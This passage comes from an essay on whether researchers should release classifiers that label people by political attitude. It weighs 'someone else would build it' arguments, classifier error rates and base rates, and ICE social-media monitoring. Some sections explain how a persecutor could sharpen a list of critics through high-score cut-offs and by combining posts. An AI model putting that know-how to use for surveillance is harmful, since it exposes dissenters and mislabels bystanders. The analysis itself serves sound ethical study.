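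OpenAI's decision therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months. The students had help that a lone attacker in an unexplored field would not have. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, and the students adapted code that another university had released for Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Their success shows that withholding a model can stop working quickly when others publish the missing pieces.

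An attitude classifier would take far less computing to reproduce than GPT-2. But GPT-2 was famous, and many capable people wanted a copy. A classifier of opinions about one dam might not interest anyone with the skills to rebuild it.

#### Kogan and Cambridge Analytica

Stillwell and Kosinski refused to give Aleksandr Kogan the myPersonality data in 2014. That year, he collected new data for Cambridge Analytica through his own Facebook app, which offered a personality test. About 270,000 people installed it, many of them for payment. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan's app might have obtained data on up to 87 million people.

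The refusal delayed the project by months at most. Kogan was a psychologist at the same university, the method was already published, and his client had money. He was the kind of determined actor that supporters of open release have in mind.

But a longer delay would have mattered, because an opportunity for misuse can disappear while an attacker is still rebuilding the classifier. In 2015 Facebook stopped existing apps from collecting most information about users' friends. If Kogan had needed another year, he could have collected data on the people who installed his app, but not on their tens of millions of friends.

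#### Face search

Large technology companies held back face search for years. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said Google had built such technology but decided not to release it because people could use it in very bad ways. Facebook later tried a face recognition app on its own employees but did not offer it to the public.

A small American company, Clearview AI, did not show the same restraint. In January 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that Clearview had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook and other websites. Police could upload a stranger's picture and see matching photographs with links to where they had appeared. Hill wrote that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year, and that its engineers had developed the software from academic papers.

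About eight years passed between Schmidt's remark and Clearview's spread among American police forces. The wait was shorter in Russia, where a service called FindFace began letting people search photographs from a social network in 2016. Face recognition also became much more accurate and easier to build during those years, so restraint by Google and Facebook cannot explain the whole delay. But the two companies already had the photographs, engineers and users, so they could probably have made face search common much sooner.

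This case best supports withholding, because few organisations could do what Google could in 2011, but it is a poor guide to a classifier that one researcher can build in a few weeks. It also suggests that restraint by leading companies does not last if the research behind a tool stays public and someone is willing to pay for the tool.

### What a release still adds

When a basic prompt already works, publishing a better one usually adds little. Oded compared a basic prompt with a carefully refined one on the Israel-Gaza comments, and accuracy rose from 83.6 to 87 per cent. Few persecutors would give up because their classifier was three or four percentage points less accurate.

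Labelled data can add more, especially in languages for which language models have had less training. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) compares ways of detecting Turkish texts that stigmatise people who stutter. Two small language models, one adapted for Turkish, received definitions and rules but no examples. They scored 67 and 72 per cent on a version of F1 when deciding whether a text was stigmatising. A classifier trained on the project's labelled texts did better, especially when the task had three categories instead of two. The researchers tested no larger language models, which might close the gap.

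A minority language may have few labelled texts of any kind. Publishing some lets researchers study opinions that earlier work has ignored, but it also helps a government that wants to monitor speakers of that language and employs few people who can read it. Releasing the same kind of dataset can therefore add little risk in English but a lot in a minority language.

A release can also prove that a classifier works. Hilbig found that the best model varied from task to task and advises researchers to check candidates against 100 to 300 hand-labelled texts before relying on them. Someone who skips this step may have a classifier that is wrong half the time. With a published test set and a known score, they can choose a model without doing this work. That evidence would matter to a company that has to justify the purchase to its managers, though perhaps not to a harassment group willing to attack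 the wrong people.

Convenience matters most to people with little skill. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential abusers of open models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. They point out that ordinary users don't have to make difficult changes themselves if someone more capable makes them and shares the result. Similarly, if researchers release an attitude classifier but decline to build a website for looking up named people, unskilled users will lack one only until a less scrupulous programmer builds it. That might take a week for a notorious public controversy and might never happen for a local one.

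Finally, a release from a university can make the practice look respectable. A government that rebuilt the software privately would get the same labels, but without a university's name attached. Leuner reports that the psychologist Alexander Todorov worries that even discussing such techniques could encourage repressive governments to try them, whether or not they work. Leuner adds that people in a targeted group may become afraid as soon as they believe their government can do this.

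## Does it matter morally that someone else would build it?

Suppose it is true that if the authors of a classifier withhold it, somebody else will build one. It may seem to follow that they do nothing wrong by releasing theirs. The argument has four steps:

1. If the authors withhold the classifier, someone else will build it, and people will do the same harm with that version.
2. So releasing the classifier makes no difference to the harm.
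3. Releasing a tool is wrong only if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. So releasing the classifier is not wrong.

The third step relies on the definition of harm that *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes as the most widely accepted: an act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. By that definition, releasing the classifier does not harm a protester whom the police would have identified anyway.

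The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the same excuse. Most people would not take it seriously, but Glover thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would find it very hard to refute.

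### When the copy is late, uncertain or different

The argument that someone else would build it works only if the other version is certain to appear, appears at once and does at least as much harm. Suppose that local employers who get hold of the hypothetical dam classifier will sack 20 opponents of the dam a year until the dispute ends in five years. If the authors release it now, 100 people will lose their jobs, compared with 80 if they withhold it and someone else releases an equally harmful copy a year later. Releasing it now therefore leads to 20 more people losing their jobs, even though the copy was certain to appear.

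If there is only a 50 per cent chance of a copy, withholding leads to 40 expected job losses, so the release adds 60. The table shows how many job losses a release adds on average, depending on how likely a copy is and how much harm it does. In every case, any copy would appear after a year.

| Chance of a copy | Copy does half the harm | Copy does the same harm | Copy does 1.5 times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
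| 100% | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| 90% | 64 | 28 | −8 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 10% | 96 | 92 | 88 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A negative number means the release saves jobs. That could happen if a careless programmer's version would wrongly label many more people as opponents. But the release saves those jobs only if the programmer then gives up or employers choose the released version instead.

Because some abusers could get a copy much sooner than others, the researchers should estimate the added harm for each group and sum the results.

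Predictions about what rivals will do can be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme that built the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

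A consequentialist would weigh the added harm against the benefits of release. If publishing the dam classifier exposed its errors and so saved 30 jobs, it would be worth the 20 extra job losses. But letting outsiders test the classifier without downloading it might bring the same benefit.

MacAskill (2014) applies similar reasoning to careers, but he asks only what a person has most altruistic reason to do and does not try to settle what anyone is obliged to do. Similarly, a team could show that releasing a classifier would do the most good and still face the objection that it has no right to take part in the harm.

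### Side effects and small contributions

Glover's main reply is that a decision has effects besides the obvious one. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. A refusal on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable, and the scientist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

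A team that withholds a classifier and explains why might similarly influence students and colleagues. It could also spend its time on a service that reports only group figures. But Glover admits that such effects do not always outweigh the reasons for taking the job, for example when a little-known scientist has a large family to support and few other prospects. A doctoral student who needs a well-cited paper may be in a similar but less serious position.

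One person's choice sometimes affects what others do, and their choices affect still more people. Glover calls this a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each sale reduces confidence and leads to more sales. If one respected laboratory publishes a tool for labelling named people, the next may find it easier to do the same. But, as Glover says, nobody can tell in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

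Glover also considers harms that many people cause together. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they return and find 100 beans on each of the 100 plates. This time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their lunch again, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any one villager. Glover argues that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

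A team might add 1,000 labelled posts to a public collection of 100,000, which a government then uses to train a classifier that finds its critics. The team can't excuse itself by saying that the classifier would have been almost as accurate without its posts, because it shares responsibility for the harm that the contributions cause together. But this reasoning does not count against a team whose classifier is identical to one that someone else would have released, because there is no extra harm to share responsibility for.

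### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will publish the same work, and tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The excuse can be circular. Suppose two teams have built equivalent classifiers, and each releases its own because it expects the other to do so. Both predictions come true, but neither classifier would be public if both teams had withheld theirs. Kagan (2011) notes that such cases seem to be a problem even for consequentialists, because the results are bad when enough people act, yet no single act seems to make a difference.

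*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested how people behave when others might do the harm anyway. Some participants decided alone whether to take money and have a mouse killed. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, eight mice died. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in the groups. Falk and Szech (2016) describe the "replacement logic" that such a rule allows, in which people tell themselves that others will do the killing if they refuse.

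The excuse that someone else would do it anyway depends on how likely the others are to refuse. If each of the other seven has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is below 1 per cent, so a person who agrees kills 0.06 extra mice on average. If each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is 48 per cent, and a person who agrees kills 3.8 extra mice on average, which is worse than the single mouse at stake for someone deciding alone. The excuse is therefore weakest in a field where most people refuse.

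Glover rejects the test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of an act has to include what other people will do. The weapons scientist should then ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, which leads back to the original answer. If the description leaves out what others will do, following the test can be disastrous. Glover's example is a country that disarms because it wishes every country would, and is destroyed because no other country did.

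A research team may also be worse off if it is the only one to withhold its classifier. It loses credit for the tool, its colleagues lose a way to check the work, and a less careful team gives abusers a similar tool anyway. This is a good objection to permanent secrecy in a field that publishes almost everything. But withholding a classifier is much less risky than disarming, since the team can still publish its finding and can release the tool later if an equivalent appears. It may lose the credit for being first by waiting, but it will not have caused a year of avoidable misuse.

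Other people may also adopt the rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. A similar agreement on attitude classifiers would be harder to maintain because so many people outside the profession can build the classifiers, but it might still influence academics. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports results from experiments on market behaviour that are consistent with the idea that a clear social norm can limit the use of the "someone else will" excuse.

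### When the most optimistic team decides

Even if every team wants to do the right thing, a harmful tool may become public because one team misjudges it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. Only one person has to act, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

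In their model, each team's estimate equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If releasing a classifier has a true value of −1, a single team will wrongly judge it beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one team makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four teams and about 82 per cent with ten.

In a field like this, someone else may well release the classifier, but predicting that they will make this mistake is no evidence that releasing it is a good idea. If several other teams have built the same tool and kept it private, a team that wants to publish should ask whether the others noticed a danger it missed.

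Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their information and reasoning, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or accept a majority vote. If they cannot consult one another, each could act only if they believe a majority would approve. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, each of four teams should release only if it estimates the value of release to be above 1, rather than above zero.

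A vote among teams able to release a classifier would leave out the people it labels. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and suggest there may be moral grounds for including everyone affected. The model also assumes the errors are independent. If all the teams overrate release because they want citations, a vote will not correct the bias.

Holding back can also be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, whose leak of the Pentagon Papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his peers with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support conformity. But they also say that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that other pressures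 may have made people in the past too reluctant to act alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect everyone in such a situation, and that people who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of it.

Ellsberg's example supports publishing a finding more than publishing a tool. He told the public what its government knew, which is closer to announcing what a classifier can infer than to releasing its weights.

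### George the chemist and complicity

The replies so far accept that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse. The British philosopher Bernard Williams challenges that idea in *Against Utilitarianism*, part of a 1973 book. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism on which people should produce as much well-being as possible.

In Williams's example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams doubts that this is right, because it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", which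 he connects with integrity.

Williams does not think side effects such as setting a bad example can explain why George might refuse, since few people would hear of his decision. But releasing a classifier is public, so Glover's points about influence and spirals apply to it better than to George's decision.

The idea of special responsibility is harder to apply to researchers than to George. He would be working directly on weapons, whereas most researchers who build attitude classifiers want to measure opinion. If someone uses a classifier to persecute people, that person is mainly responsible. The researchers could even cite Williams in their defence, since he distinguishes what a person does from what others do.

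The fact that someone else would build a classifier doesn't remove all blame from those who do, because a person who knowingly helps someone else do wrong shares some of the blame even if another helper was available. A getaway driver, for example, is still partly to blame for a robbery if the robbers had a second driver waiting. On this view, researchers who give a police force a tool for finding government critics are complicit in any arrests that result, even if a rival company would have supplied one.

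Researchers are more complicit in misuse when they know who will misuse the tool, when the tool needs little further work, and when they could easily have met their research aims in another way. By those standards, a website that labels any named account is much harder to defend than a paper reporting the percentage of people who oppose a dam. The researchers behind the paper may have foreseen that someone could copy the method, but almost any useful research can help a wrongdoer.

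Glover worries that people who refuse to take part may avoid guilt themselves but leave other people worse off. He calls their attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks people can admire a refusal and still believe it was the wrong decision.

His criticism is most persuasive when refusing makes the outcome worse, as it might in George's case or if the only alternative were a more harmful classifier. If the alternative would do exactly the same harm, refusing leaves the victims no worse off, and complicity is a reason to refuse. A consequentialist could still favour release for its benefits to research, but someone who objects to complicity would ask whether researchers could get those benefits without giving persecutors the tool.

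## Counting opinions and naming people: what classifier errors do

When an attitude is rare, a classifier can be accurate enough to estimate how many people hold it and still be wrong about most of the people it labels as holding it. This matters for release because many researchers need only the total, while a persecutor needs to identify individuals.

### Why most names on a list can be wrong

The share of flagged people who hold the attitude depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of the population that holds it. Sensitivity is the share of those people whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

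Suppose a government wants to find opponents of a new law among one million accounts, and 2 per cent of the accounts belong to opponents. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent.

| | Opponents | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |

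Precision, the share of flagged people who really are opponents, is 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27 per cent. It is this low because people who aren't opponents outnumber opponents by 49 to 1, so many are flagged even though each has only a 5 per cent chance of it.

The general formula is the one that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests:

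precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of the whole population that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. Here the result is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27. The next table shows results for the same classifier at different base rates.

| Base rate | Flagged, out of a million | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
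|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 135,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 2% | 67,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 50,850 | 49,950 | 2% |

A developer who tests this classifier on equal numbers of opponents and other people will therefore report an F1 score of 0.92. On the million accounts, its F1 score for finding opponents would be 0.41. It would need a specificity of about 99.8 per cent to reach 90 per cent precision on those accounts without missing more opponents.

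Overall accuracy does not show the problem. The classifier labels 94.9 per cent of the accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would label about 98 per cent correctly. Critics made a similar point about the 2017 face study, and Kosinski and Wang agreed that calling every man straight would be more accurate than their classifier. They replied that raw accuracy is a poor measure for rare traits, since a program can score well without finding anyone who has the trait.

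### Recovering the total

Simply counting the flagged accounts would suggest that 6.7 per cent of people oppose the law, more than three times the true figure. Even very accurate classifiers can miscount in this way. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 rooftops have solar panels. A classifier that correctly labels 98 per cent of the roofs with panels and 97 per cent of those without will count 125 roofs with panels.

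A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards to the right total. The share flagged consists of correct flags and wrong ones:

share flagged = (sensitivity × true share) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the million accounts, that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 / 0.85, which is exactly 2 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works because the researcher needs to know only how often the classifier makes mistakes, not which 49,000 people it flagged wrongly.

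The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how well the error rates are estimated. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), a rapid test for HIV was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent. The correction reduced this to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been close to zero or several times the estimate. Most of the uncertainty arose because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

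The same problem affects attitude classifiers. If the researchers measured specificity on 1,000 people who did not oppose the law, the margin of error around their estimate of 2 per cent would be about 1.6 percentage points. With 10,000 people, it would be about 0.5 points. When an attitude is rare, checking that many people can use up much of what automatic labelling saves.

### When the error rates change

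The correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in the new population as in the one where researchers tested it. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) explains in machine-learning terms that the share of people in each category may change, but the mix of features within each category must stay the same. For example, opponents may become more common, but they must still write like the opponents in the test.

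The table shows what happens if researchers use the old rates of 90 and 95 per cent when the real rates have changed. The true share of opponents is 2 per cent in every row.

| Real error rates in the new population | Share flagged | "Corrected" estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity falls to 93% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Specificity rises to 97% | 4.7% | −0.3% |

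A small change in specificity distorts the estimate most because it affects the 98 per cent of people who are not opponents. Researchers can at least see that the negative estimate is wrong. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below zero or above 100 per cent means the assumed error rates cannot be right for this population. But 4.3 per cent looks reasonable, and the researchers could not tell from the output that it is more than double the true figure.

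Error rates often change when a classifier is used on new groups, because researchers tend to test classifiers on people whose views are easy to find out. *I Won the Election!* (2021), a study of warning labels on Twitter, used a tool that had been 92 per cent accurate for US senators and 85 per cent accurate for users who stated their politics in earlier tests. When one of the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen users from the study by hand, the tool's labels matched the researcher's for 79 per cent of them.

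In *Every Colour You Are*, Graells-Garrido, Baeza-Yates and Lalmas (2020) found a similar drop when they classified 663,000 Twitter users in Argentina and Chile by their stance on abortion. They trained the classifier on people who used slogans such as "#prolife" or "#legalabortion". On such people it had a precision of 93 per cent and a recall of 92 per cent. On 1,019 other users they labelled by hand, the figures were 88 and 84 per cent. They used this hand-labelled group to adjust the classifier's confidence scores, and added an "undisclosed" category for people near the middle.

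*Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction* (Chen, Walker and Saligrama, 2023) explains why such a drop is likely. People who declare their politics online tend to have strong views, so a classifier trained only on them will probably do badly on moderates, who are the majority and say less.

The safest remedy is to draw a new random sample from the population under study, label it by hand and measure the error rates again. Researchers comparing groups need to do this for each group. Suppose two regions both have 2 per cent opponents, but the classifier's specificity is 95 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other because people there write differently. Assuming 95 per cent for both would give estimates of 2 and 7.8 per cent, making opposition appear much more common in the second region.

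### Estimating shares without labelling people

Researchers call estimating group shares "quantification". *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition for such methods, notes that in most studies of sentiment on Twitter, researchers aren't interested in the true label of any single tweet. If researchers could release a tool that estimates only group shares, they might give each other most of what they need without giving anyone a list of people labeled by attitude.

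In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) tested how far accuracy about groups can be separated from accuracy about individuals. They wanted companies to be able to check, for example, whether their software approves loans equally often for black and white applicants, without recording anyone's race. They found two methods that estimated group shares accurately even when the underlying classifier did badly on individuals, in some tests worse than guessing.

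This is encouraging, but it does not make the software safe to release. Every method tested first runs a classifier on each person and then corrects the total, so anyone with the software can see the individual labels. Those labels were poor mainly when the training data had a very different mix of groups from the test data, and a malicious user could find better-matched training data.

Fabris and colleagues also describe how a tool meant for groups came to label individuals. Health researchers designed Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to measure racial disparities in care across a population. Others later used it to identify people who might be owed money because car lenders had discriminated against them. They wanted to compensate victims, so people can start applying a group-level tool to individuals without any malice.

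Some methods avoid individual labels by comparing whole collections of text. For example, if the word "betrayal" appears in 30 per cent of posts against a treaty and 5 per cent of other posts, and it appears in 10 per cent of a new collection, then the share of posts against the treaty in that collection is about (10 − 5) / (30 − 5), or 20 per cent. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with one word in place of the classifier. A practical method would combine many words.

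Even a table showing how often each side uses each word is enough to build a crude classifier, since a post full of words that opponents favour probably comes from an opponent. The only really safe release is the finished estimates, such as the percentage opposed in each region each month, provided that the groups are large. Other researchers could use those figures but could not apply the method to a new subject.

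Group estimates would be enough for most studies that track opinion over time or compare regions, but not for research on how individuals change. Graells-Garrido and colleagues compared the stances of 11,931 users in mid-2017 and mid-2018, as Chile and then Argentina debated abortion laws. Argentines tended to move towards supporting abortion rights, and younger people moved that way more than those over 40. Group totals can't show individual changes that cancel out, such as 1,000 people switching sides in each direction.

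Studies of how individuals change their opinions are also more exposed to error than they may appear. If a classifier mislabels 10 per cent of people each of two times, and its mistakes are independent, 18 per cent of people who never changed their minds will seem to have switched. Graells-Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that they had no labelled cases of real changes of opinion to test against. Researchers in this area have a good reason to want person-level labels, but they need to check them carefully, and they can still choose to publish only group results.

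### Why error does not protect people

A list that is 73 per cent wrong can still help a persecutor. A list of people chosen at random would be 98 per cent wrong, and the classifier cuts the search from a million accounts to 67,000. At one minute per account, a clerk working 40 hours a week would need about eight years to check every account, but about 28 weeks to check the flagged ones.

A persecutor can also pick only the surest cases. Most classifiers give each person a score, and the user decides how high a score must be for the label to apply. Kosinski and Wang illustrate this with a classifier that ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five photographs of each.

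| Men selected | Actually gay | Precision | Share of the 70 gay men found | Gay men expected in a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% | 7 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% | 2.1 |
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% | 0.7 |

Shortening the list makes it more accurate but leaves out more of the people sought. This is a serious drawback for a researcher who wants to count everyone, but it hardly matters to a persecutor who wants ten people to make an example of.

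The same approach could work on the million accounts. Suppose a stricter cut-off finds only 30 per cent of the opponents but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other people. The list would contain 6,000 opponents and 980 others, a precision of 86 per cent. A real classifier could achieve this only if its scores separate the two groups well enough, and the published precision at the normal cut-off does not rule that out.

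Confidence scores can be informative even when a language model generates them itself. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's party labels were no better than guesses on the texts where its confidence scores were lowest, but had an F1 score above 0.8 where they were highest.

Combining posts also helps. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) predicted the party leanings of Polish Twitter users by taking the most common label across between one and 15 posts each. Using more posts "drastically improves" the results. Suppose the government lists people only if the classifier flags two separate posts, with the same error rates for each post as before. If the mistakes are independent, the list will contain 16,200 opponents and 2,450 other people, and precision will rise from 27 to 87 per cent.

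In practice the mistakes are not independent, because the same person wrote both posts. If the classifier mislabels one of someone's jokes, it will probably mislabel others. Combining posts removes random errors much better than it removes errors caused by a person's usual way of writing.

Some users of a list do not care whether it includes people by mistake. An employer with 200 applicants for one job loses little by wrongly rejecting ten of them. A government that wants to frighten people into silence may benefit from some false accusations, because people can't feel safe just by keeping their opinions to themselves if the innocent are also accused.

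Errors therefore add victims but do little to protect the original targets. In the million accounts, the classifier misses 2,000 opponents and wrongly labels 49,000 other people as opponents. These people may find it hard to clear their names, because no test can prove what someone thinks and a real opponent would also deny the label.

### Who gets the wrong label

People who take no side are at particular risk of being mislabelled. In the study of Bluesky users, Rostami and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 91 per cent of people who opposed a candidate but only 67 per cent of those who were neutral. It labelled 19 per cent of the neutral users as supporters, typically because they had quoted the candidate or reported good news about the campaign.

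If a classifier made that mistake with 19 per cent of the 980,000 people who hold no such view, it would wrongly flag about 186,000 of them. The real number would probably be lower, because the Bluesky users posted a lot about politics and most people post less that a classifier could misread. But journalists, and anyone else who shares political news without comment, would be at higher risk than average.

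Classifiers may also mislabel ironic writers. Sucu and colleagues give the example "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!", which could be sincere or sarcastic depending on who wrote it. On Bluesky, about a third of the classifier's errors were failures of reasoning, and sarcasm and irony were particular problems. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested sarcasm detection in posts that mix Hindi and English. The language models repeatedly misclassified sentences that mentioned political figures or parties, and often had trouble with slang and offensive words. Political satire may combine all of these features.

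The evidence on dialect is strongest for judgements of tone. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 short texts in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with identical content, and asked 19 language models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 were more likely to call the dialect version angry, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic, by 9 points. Törnberg constructed the texts rather than collecting them from speakers. This isolates the effect of dialect but may exaggerate it if dialect features are more frequent in the texts than in ordinary writing.

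*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reviews earlier work in which toxicity detectors flagged the dialect more often than equivalent standard English, and the usual methods of removing bias from the models did not solve the problem. A classifier for hostility or extremism could easily have the same fault.

Stance detection seems to suffer less from dialect bias. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five language models on tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. They found average gaps of only 4 to 9 percentage points between dialects in how often the models recognised a stance. The abstract describes significant stereotypes, including a link between the dialect and opposition to Trump, but in the detailed results that link is small and appears mainly in one model. The study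 had only 339 tweets in the dialect and relied on software to estimate which tweets those were.

How complicated the writing was made a bigger difference on some subjects. The models tended to associate complicated writing with opposition to marijuana and simple writing with support for it. In the worst case, a model was about 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the text was simple. A person who opposed legalisation in plain words could therefore end up on a list of supporters. These models were small or old, so newer ones may do better, but Törnberg also tested GPT-5 and still found a strong effect of dialect on tone.

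Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing the model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal such errors. If speakers of a dialect write 5 per cent of the posts, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of theirs. The classifier could mislabel a third of those and still score 95 per cent overall. Because the mistakes come from how people write, they will recur across a person's posts, and combining those posts may only make the wrong label look more certain.

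## Who labels people by attitude today, and what the law forbids

Governments and private groups already list people by their opinions, sometimes with software but often without it. The best-documented current programme is run by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. On 1 December 2026 the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that ICE planned to monitor "all social media activities" in real time. Their main evidence was a list of requirements for contractors, dated 28 May 2025, and a privacy assessment that ICE published that August.

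### What ICE authorised, sought and did

Some news coverage does not clearly distinguish between what ICE allowed itself to do, what it asked contractors to provide and what it has done.

| Stage | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Authorised, August 2025 | Two ICE units may continuously monitor public posts, take screenshots and write daily intelligence reports |
| Sought, May 2025 | Daily reports on "negative references to ICE", ratings of posts as positive, neutral or negative, psychological profiles, users' locations and deleted posts |
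| Bought, September 2025 | Three years of threat monitoring, for up to $8.19 million |
| Reported as done by August 2026 | Daily reports, dossiers on people whose posts seemed threatening, hundreds of subpoenas to identify anonymous users, and visits from agents |

The authorisation comes from ICE itself. According to an extract from the *Monitor*'s article in lamplighter's forum post *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* (2026), ICE will not directly notify people whose posts it collects, and people can avoid collection only by not posting or by limiting who can see their posts.

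*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the May 2025 requirements. ICE (2025) circulated them that June to find out which small businesses could do the work, not to award a contract. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), citing federal contract data, reports that ICE hired Amivero, a Virginia company, in September. The award does not prove that Amivero supplies everything in the requirements.

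The best evidence of what ICE has done comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Hannah Critchfield, one of its reporters, said in PBS's *ICE Is Watching* (2026) that contractors look for possible threats to staff and for speech that might disrupt ICE's work. Their dossiers can include a person's home address, date of birth, Social Security number and criminal history. If they cannot identify someone, ICE may send the platform a subpoena.

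ICE tried to identify a Reddit user through a subpoena. In the period the subpoena covered, the user had posted about the agency three times, each time criticising immigration agents after an officer had killed a US citizen. Critchfield found that many people had been investigated for online speech but few had been charged. Some cases involved serious offences. An Oklahoma man, for example, was convicted of threatening to kill federal agents.

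The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, denies trying to suppress free speech and says ICE investigates credible threats. It cites an 8,000 per cent rise in death threats against officers. YAC News reports that DHS would not give the annual number of threats behind that percentage, so outsiders cannot judge how many more threats there were.

### Does ICE sort posts as positive, neutral or negative?

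ICE has asked contractors to label people by attitude. In a draft from late 2024, it wanted them to analyse "social media sentiment (i.e. positive, neutral, and negative)" over periods of up to a month and to report the number of negative references to the agency. The same wording appears in ICE's *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020). Maxwell and YAC News report that ICE also asked for this rating of posts in the May 2025 version.

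These sources do not show how contractors assign the labels, how often the labels are wrong, or whether a negative label can start an investigation. A post's sentiment is also an unreliable sign of what its author thinks of ICE, since an angry post may be defending its officers.

In the 2024 draft, ICE wanted the sentiment results as totals and trends, as an opinion researcher would. But the same contractor also had to identify people who seemed threatening, assess whether they had "a proclivity for violence", and look for signs such as "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Empathy with a group is an attitude, so this part of the work labels people as well as posts.

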